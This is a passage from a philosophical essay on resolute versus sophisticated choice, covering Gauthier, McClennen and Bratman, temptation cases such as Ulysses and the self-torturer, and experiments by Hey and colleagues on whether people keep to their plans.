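The 1994 article set aside changes in what the agent values. Gauthier took them up in *Resolute Choice and Rational Deliberation* (1997). According to Uzan-Milofsky, he argued there that resolute choice is too rigid for people whose preferences change as a choice approaches. He distinguished "vanishing-point" preferences, which a person acknowledges when a choice is not imminent, from "proximate" preferences, which she has when it is close.

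Uzan-Milofsky's example is Michelle, who wants to be slim but craves cake whenever she passes the bakery on her way to work. She can take a longer route or resolve to walk past. Resolving is better by McClennen's condition, because walking past saves both selves the detour. Gauthier thought the strength of the craving also mattered and proposed a "threshold of immediacy". To find out whether her craving is above the threshold, Michelle asks herself at the bakery whether she would rather give in every time she has a craving this strong or never give in to one. If she would rather never give in, the craving is below the threshold and she should follow her vanishing-point preference. If she would rather give in every time, it is above the threshold and acting on it is rational.

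To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose Michelle will have ten such cravings, including today's, and each cake she eats sets back her goal of being slim by 2. At the bakery, she values today's cake at 6 and each of the other nine, which are still far off, at 1. Eating only today's cake is worth 6 − 2 = 4, so she is tempted. Eating all ten is worth 6 + 9 − 20 = −5, which is worse than eating none. The craving is below the threshold, so she should walk past. If she values today's cake at 20 instead, eating all ten is worth 20 + 9 − 20 = 9, and the craving is above the threshold. If she foresees a craving this strong and still wants to be slim, she should take the longer route.

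The later self's enjoyment of the temptation therefore matters to Gauthier, though not to McClennen. By Gauthier's threshold, resolve would be irrational if Ulysses's desire to stay with the Sirens were strong enough, and he should have himself tied to the mast instead.

Uzan-Milofsky suspects that a craving above the threshold only reveals that Michelle's vanishing-point preference has changed. Gauthier could reply that even in the second case, Michelle would prefer to eat no cake if she considered the matter a month ahead, when every cake is worth 1 to her and costs her 2. Her view from a distance has stayed the same, although she would reject it at the bakery. The threshold doesn't explain why her judgment at the bakery should take priority.

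In one passage, Uzan-Milofsky presents Gauthier's argument as directed against separability, but in another she writes that he disagreed with McClennen's rejection of it. The 1994 article helps to reconcile these descriptions. Gauthier let the agent reconsider at every step, as separability does, but he told her to compare keeping her assurance with never having given it. Someone who faced the remaining options afresh would have no assurance to consider and would not return the help or drink the toxin. So Gauthier's test strictly violates separability, as resolute choice does. The threshold adds cases in which his view and separability support the same act, because a strong enough proximate preference overrides the plan.

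### Later views of cooperation

Both philosophers later judged cooperation by its joint outcome. An outcome is Pareto-optimal if nobody could do better without someone else doing worse, so harvesting alone is not Pareto-optimal for the two farmers.

McClennen developed this view in *An Alternative Model of Rational Cooperation*, a chapter of *Justice, Political Liberalism, and Utilitarianism*, edited by Fleurbaey, Salles and Weymark (2008). He began with people who want the same thing, such as two friends trying to find each other. He thought they would ask how to meet rather than how best to respond to each other's predicted choices. Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Practical Rationality and Preference* notes that he also used coordination games in an essay for a collection in Gauthier's honour.

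McClennen then extended the model to people whose interests partly conflict. Under standard theory, such people need costly monitoring and punishment to keep an agreement, and they reopen its terms whenever one side gains bargaining power. McClennen's "full cooperators" avoid these costs by following agreed rules that each judges to be to his own advantage, even when breaking a rule would have higher expected utility. Other considerations can override their commitment, but full cooperators do not take advantage of other people's compliance. McClennen thought it plausible that everyone does better under full cooperation than under strategic bargaining, but he acknowledged that he had not proved it.

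Gauthier reached a similar position in *Twenty-Five On* (2013), which looked back at *Morals by Agreement*. Hurley's review of Gauthier's collection *Rational Deliberation* describes how Gauthier came to reject the "dogma that individual actions are rational only if maximizing". Gauthier found it implausible that an interaction could be fully rational if some people could have done better without anyone else doing worse. In *Achieving Pareto-Optimality* (2013), he argued that rational agents cooperate to bring about an agreed outcome, on terms set by a social contract, rather than each seeking the best reply to the others.

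Both theories therefore support cooperation, but McClennen objected less to maximization than Gauthier did. He thought orthodox theorists had a plausible case for maximization, and that their mistake was to treat other people's choices as fixed facts to respond to.

They also disagreed about how to divide the gains from cooperation. McClennen's full cooperators share them equally unless an unequal division is better for everyone. Gauthier favoured "maximin proportional gain", which expresses each person's gain as a fraction of the most he could get and makes the smallest fraction as large as possible. Suppose Ann could gain at most 12 and Ben at most 4, and Ben gains 1 for every 3 that Ann gives up. McClennen's principle gives them 3 each, while Gauthier's gives each of them half of their maximum, 6 for Ann and 2 for Ben.

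McClennen continued to defend cooperation on the ground that it furthers whatever interests people have. Gauthier came to think that benefit was only one source of reasons. In a late essay he compared morality with friendship. A person who acts only for his own benefit is not a true friend, and so misses the benefits of friendship. In the same way, Gauthier argued, only people who treat a promise as a reason in itself can enjoy the benefits of a moral life.

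## Is resolute choice unstable when the time comes to act?

Critics who call resolute choice unstable can mean several things. They may mean that the reason for a plan has lapsed by the time the agent has to act. The woman in the toxin puzzle already has her million dollars when she is due to drink, and the farmer whose crops ripen first has already harvested his crops when he is due to help his neighbor. They may mean that the agent will give in to temptation, as dieters often do. Or they may mean that a theory of rationality is unstable if the people who follow it would want to restrict their own future choices.

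None of these breaches dynamic consistency as McClennen defines it. His condition requires only that a plan acceptable at the start stays acceptable later if the agent has learned nothing unforeseen. The early farmer always expected to have his crops in before he returned the help, so he has learned nothing unforeseen, and if he is resolute he still finds the plan acceptable. Anyone who says he shouldn't is applying separability, which McClennen rejected. An agent who gives in may still think she should have kept to her plan, in which case the plan stayed acceptable and she failed to follow it. A wish to tie one's hands is also compatible with dynamic consistency, since the sophisticated Ulysses satisfies the condition by having himself tied to the mast.

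That wish counts mainly against sophisticated choice, but neither McClennen nor Gauthier avoids it entirely. If the later Ulysses likes the mast enough, McClennen's argument no longer supports sailing unbound, and Ulysses has to pay the crew. Gauthier's 1994 test rules out sincerely making a threat that would be ruinous to carry out, even if its expected value is positive, so the agent would gain from a machine that carried it out automatically. Updateless decision theory tells an agent to follow the policy that looked best before it received its information. In an online forum exchange about the theory, participants use "dynamic stability" to mean not needing such commitments.

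### Acting against preference

The legal philosopher Claire Finkelstein, who contributed *Rational Temptation* (2001) to a collection in Gauthier's honour, has posed a dilemma for resolute plans. Suppose Ulysses plans to sail home and can now hear the Sirens. If he prefers to stay, the plan requires him to act against his preference, which is impossible. If he prefers to sail home, he will do so anyway and the plan is unnecessary.

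Gauthier answers that people can act against their preferences. Whether he is right depends partly on what a preference is. In *Rational Self-Commitment*, Verbeek (2007) attributes to the social theorist Jon Elster the view that a person prefers one thing to another if and only if she chooses it when offered both. Nobody can act against a preference in this sense, but the definition doesn't rule out Ulysses sailing home. It only implies that if he does, he preferred to. Verbeek follows the economist Amartya Sen in rejecting this definition, and treats preferences as comparative judgments of value. A person can judge one option better and choose another, as weak-willed people do. Gauthier can therefore meet the charge that acting against preference is impossible, but he still has to show that it is rational here when it is a fault in weak-willed people.

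Howard Sobel found it mysterious how an intention could make an act rational. In an example that Mintoff discusses, Sobel offers someone a nickel for intending now to hand over a red pencil in five minutes. She gets the nickel whether or not she hands over the pencil. It seems that a rational person could form this intention, yet handing over the pencil is a slight bother and earns her nothing. Sobel suggested that a person can sometimes decide so firmly that she makes herself unable to do anything else, as if she had handcuffed herself to the stove to avoid answering the door. Mintoff objects that this state is not an intention, because a woman handcuffed to a stove may still want to open the door, and she cannot reconsider if staying put turns out to be a mistake. Verbeek criticises Scott Shapiro's similar proposal that a genuine decision removes the other option. If that were so, weakness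 of will would be easy to cure, because anyone who really decided to do the right thing would do it.

McClennen's answer to the dilemma is that Ulysses does prefer to sail home, but only because he planned to. The plan is necessary because he would otherwise prefer to stay. This leaves the question of how the preference arises. Mintoff quotes three ways an earlier intention might indirectly support an act, which the philosopher Michael Bratman suggested but didn't endorse. The agent might simply like carrying out her intentions, but McClennen wanted a defence of resolve that didn't rely on such a taste. She might take her intention as evidence that she will act on it, but predicting that she will act doesn't give her a reason to. Or she might take it as evidence that her present reasons favour the act, but Ulysses already knows what his reasons are. McClennen therefore needs the plan to change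 a rational agent's preference directly, and his critics see no reason why it should.

In *Two Gauthiers?*, MacIntosh (1989) raised a similar dilemma against constrained maximization. He argued that the farmer who is helped first should drop his cooperative disposition once he has been helped, and that if he cannot, he does not return the help voluntarily. Mintoff replied that, on a suitable account of intention, constraint can be both rational and voluntary. On this account, intentions tend to persist unless relevant new information arrives, and the neighbour's help is not new information because the farmer's plan assumed it.

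Wlodek Rabinowicz proposed a compromise he called "wise choice". A wise chooser looks ahead, as a sophisticated chooser does, and rejects any plan that she will have reason to abandon. But she also considers the possibility that adopting a plan will change her later preferences. Ulysses sails unbound if he foresees that his preference will adjust to the plan, and chooses the mast if he foresees that it won't. In *Justifying Rational Choice*, Verbeek notes that Rabinowicz's theory rejects both separability and the requirement to make the same plan in one step or several. The theory never requires anyone to act against a preference, but it doesn't help people whose preferences fail to adjust.

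### Reasons that lapse

A reason for making a plan need not be a reason for the planned act. In *Rational Self-Commitment*, Verbeek imagines Ulysses walking home from the office past a bar called the Sirens, where his friends will invite him in. He expects to want a drink when he hears them, but doesn't trust the judgment he will make at the door. Deciding in advance protects him from a last-minute mistake. He has this reason when he decides, and Verbeek argues that the decision makes it irrational, though still possible, to go in. The argument works for people who have grounds to distrust their later judgment. The early farmer has no such grounds, because he will see accurately that returning the help gains him nothing.

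Bratman defended keeping plans by arguing that people are planning creatures. He wrote in *A Planning Agent's Self-Governance Over Time* (2017) that plans settle practical questions and guide almost everything people do intentionally. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes his "no-regret condition", by which a planner considers how she will see things when the plan ends and generally avoids changing it in ways she will regret.

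Warren Quinn's puzzle of the self-torturer shows how Bratman's condition works. A man wears a device that passes an electric current through his body, with settings from 0 to 1,000. Each week he can receive $10,000 for moving up one setting, but he can never permanently go back down. He cannot feel the difference between neighbouring settings, so each step seems worth taking, but at the highest settings he would be in agony and would wish he had stayed at 0. Suppose he plans to stop at 15. When he gets there, he prefers 16, and if he revises his plan every time he prefers the next setting, he will end up at 1,000. Since he would regret this, Bratman's condition requires him to stop at 15.

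The condition supports fewer plans than resolute choice does. The woman who takes the million dollars and leaves the toxin alone will be glad the next day, and the early farmer who breaks his word will be in Florida with 6 instead of 4. Neither will regret abandoning the plan, so the condition gives neither a reason to carry it out. Whether it supports Ulysses's plan to sail home depends on how he would look back on his stay with the Sirens. Supporting fewer plans may be an advantage, because according to the encyclopedia, philosophers widely agree that the self-torturer should stop but don't agree that it is rational to drink the toxin.

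Sergio Tenenbaum and Diana Raffman doubt that even the self-torturer needs a plan. In one of their examples, someone takes a break from an important memo to surf the web. One more second of surfing never prevents her from finishing, but she has to stop at some point. They think she only needs to stop in time, whether or not she chose the moment beforehand. Bratman has since moved closer to McClennen. According to the encyclopedia's 2025 revision, he suggests in later work that when a rational person should keep to a plan against her current preferences, there may be rational pressure to change those preferences.

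Sun argues in *The Normative Power of Resolutions* that a resolution itself creates a reason, much as a promise does, and that it can be rational to act on this reason even after temptation has changed the agent's preferences or judgment. If so, Ulysses still has a reason to sail home when he hears the song. A common objection, to which Sun replies, is that people could then make any act rational just by resolving to do it. The comparison with promising also faces a difficulty, because a promise is owed to someone else, who can insist on it, whereas a person can presumably release herself from a resolution.

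### The argument from success

McClennen defends resolve on the practical ground that resolute choosers do better. But resisting temptation still means acting against one's preferences at the time, so it looks irrational when judged by those preferences. Johanna Thoma's *Temptation and preference-based instrumental rationality* (2018) presents this as a puzzle and argues that solving it requires being explicit about the standard for judging an action.

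David Velleman objected that success cannot supply this standard without circularity, because picking a principle of rational choice for its success is itself a choice that some principle of rational choice must govern. He concluded that finding the right principle is a matter for theoretical reasoning, like finding out a fact. Verbeek shares this intuition but thinks the objection will not move a committed pragmatist, who judges a principle only by whether accepting it brings success. In the toxin puzzle, resolve brings success because the intention alone earns the money, so a pragmatist who accepts resolute choice for that reason resembles someone who believes something because the belief is profitable.

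Gauthier had rejected this comparison between action and belief, but Verbeek replies that Gauthier drew it wrongly. Truth is the aim of belief as success is the aim of action, so the comparison should be with someone who ignores good methods of inquiry and ends up with more true beliefs. This could happen by luck, but she could not know at the time that it would, just as the buyer of a winning lottery ticket could not know that it would win. Verbeek infers that a rational method of choosing, like a rational method of inquiry, can sometimes fail.

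He also argues that success gives no guidance when there is no best outcome. In his example, an agent faces three possible states of the world and has no idea how likely each is. She chooses the option with the smallest maximum regret, where regret in a state is the difference between the most she could have got in that state and what she gets.

| Option | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 | Maximum regret with A, B and C | Maximum regret with A and C |
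|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $5 | $2 | $10 | 8 | 8 |
| B | $10 | $5 | $1 | 9 | – |
| C | $0 | $10 | $4 | 10 | 6 |

When all three options are available, the best payoff in every state is $10. In the three states, A falls short of it by 5, 8 and 0, B by 0, 5 and 9, and C by 10, 0 and 6, so she chooses A. Now suppose she has to either take B at once or give it up and choose later between A and C. Without B, the best payoff in state 1 is only $5. The regrets are then 0, 8 and 0 for A and 5, 0 and 6 for C, so she chooses C. (Verbeek's table gives A a regret of 5 in state 1, but this doesn't affect the result.) Her preference reverses as Ulysses's does, although she judges by the same standard throughout.

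In pairwise comparisons, she prefers A to B (5 against 9), B to C (5 against 10) and C to A (6 against 8), so no option beats both of the others. Verbeek nevertheless thinks she should plan on A and keep to it. Regret compares what she gets with everything she could have had, including B, so she should still take B into account after giving it up. McClennen's test also favors A, because a sophisticated chooser would end up with B, and she prefers A to B. The example therefore supports resolve, but the case rests on how the agent evaluates her options and not on success alone.

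Verbeek borrows a case from Gauthier that is more awkward for McClennen. Mark, who is eleven, can't stand girls but has noticed that older boys become infatuated with them, and he expects the same to happen to him. He could prevent it by going to an all-male military boarding school, which he would hate. The resolute plan is to stay at his local school and avoid girls. Both the earlier and the later Mark would presumably prefer that to the boarding school, so the plan passes McClennen's test. Yet Verbeek thinks it obvious that Mark should let his preferences change instead of making such a plan, because he has no reason to distrust his later judgment. McClennen could reply that Mark doesn't yet understand what he will come to value, so he will learn something unforeseen that frees him to reconsider. But McClennen can't give this reply if Mark's values simply change as he expects.

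According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Chrisoula Andreou argued in 2023 that rationality must take account of how people appraise outcomes as well as how they rank them. Her argument bears on cases with no best outcome. The self-torturer prefers each setting to the one below it but prefers 0 to 1,000, so his preferences form a cycle and don't identify a best place to stop. He can still find some settings acceptable and agony unacceptable, which is enough to criticise a series of choices that leads to agony, even though each step followed his preferences. The Encyclopedia also recommends her 2022 study of commitment and resoluteness.

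### The risk of giving in

Whether someone should rely on resolve depends on how likely she is to keep to her plan, what precommitment costs and how bad it would be to give in. By the earlier self's values, Ulysses should sail unbound only if his probability of holding out is greater than

(mast − staying) / (sailing home − staying).

With the original values, the threshold is 0.8. If the mast were worth only 5 instead of 8, it would fall to 0.5. If staying meant death, with a value of −90, he would need more than 0.98. Resolve is therefore most attractive when precommitment requires a large sacrifice and failure is tolerable. Uzan-Milofsky gives a case in which precommitment requires no sacrifice. Michelle wants to avoid cake and can keep none at home, so she gains nothing by having cake there and resolving not to eat it.

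Experiments give some idea of how often people follow their plans when choosing between gambles. In *Naïve, Resolute or Sophisticated?*, Hey and Lotito (2007) gave 50 students at the University of York 12 decision trees. In one tree, students first chose between going on and taking a gamble with a 25 per cent chance of paying £31 and a 75 per cent chance of paying £1. Students who went on had a 25 per cent chance of reaching a second choice, between £30 for certain and an 80 per cent chance of £50. Those who didn't reach it got nothing.

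Some people prefer at the outset to go on and try for the £50, but would prefer the certain £30 if they reached the second choice. Hey and Lotito's "naive" choosers, who are myopic in McClennen's sense, go on and then take the £30. Resolute choosers go on and try for the £50. Sophisticated choosers foresee that they would take the £30, so they choose the first gamble, which pays £1 more than going on and taking the £30, whatever happens.

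After 15 minutes with each set of four trees, the students also bid in auctions for the chance to play each one. Hey and Lotito compared each student's choices and bids with what each type would do, allowing for random error. The naive type fitted 25 students best, the resolute type 20 and the sophisticated type 5. The distinction matters only for people who depart from expected utility theory. Among the 28 students who clearly did so, 15 fitted the naive type best, 12 the resolute and 1 the sophisticated. Hey and Lotito had expected resolve to be difficult, and they suggested that the long preparation helped students form a strategy and keep to it.

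Hey and Panaccione (2009), in *Myopic, Naive, Resolute or Sophisticated?*, found more resolute behaviour with a simpler task. They gave 71 participants in Rome, mostly students, 27 problems. In each problem, a participant divided €40 between two options, and chance selected one of them. She then divided the money she had put on that option between two further options, and chance again selected one. If the experimenters drew that problem for payment at the end, she kept the money she had put on the last option selected. Resolute participants keep to the division that looked best at the outset, naive ones work out the second division afresh, and sophisticated ones anticipate this when they make the first. Hey and Panaccione used "myopic" only for people who treat the first division as if it were the last. They classified 39 participants as resolute, 16 as sophisticated, 9 as naive and 7 as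 myopic, but for 35 of the 71, no type fitted significantly better than all the others at the 5 per cent level.

Georgalos (2016) found a different result in an investment experiment where participants did not know the exact probabilities. Most of those whose choices were sensitive to this uncertainty were sophisticated, and few were resolute. The proportion of resolute people therefore seems to vary with the task. None of these experiments involved a craving like Michelle's.

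The results suggest that some people carry out plans they would not choose afresh, which is evidence against the view that resolve is impossible. They do not show whether these people acted against their preferences, as Gauthier allows, or came to prefer what they had planned, as McClennen holds. They also cannot show which way of choosing is rational. The most common type in Hey and Lotito's experiment was the naive chooser, whom few theorists would take as a model of rational choice.
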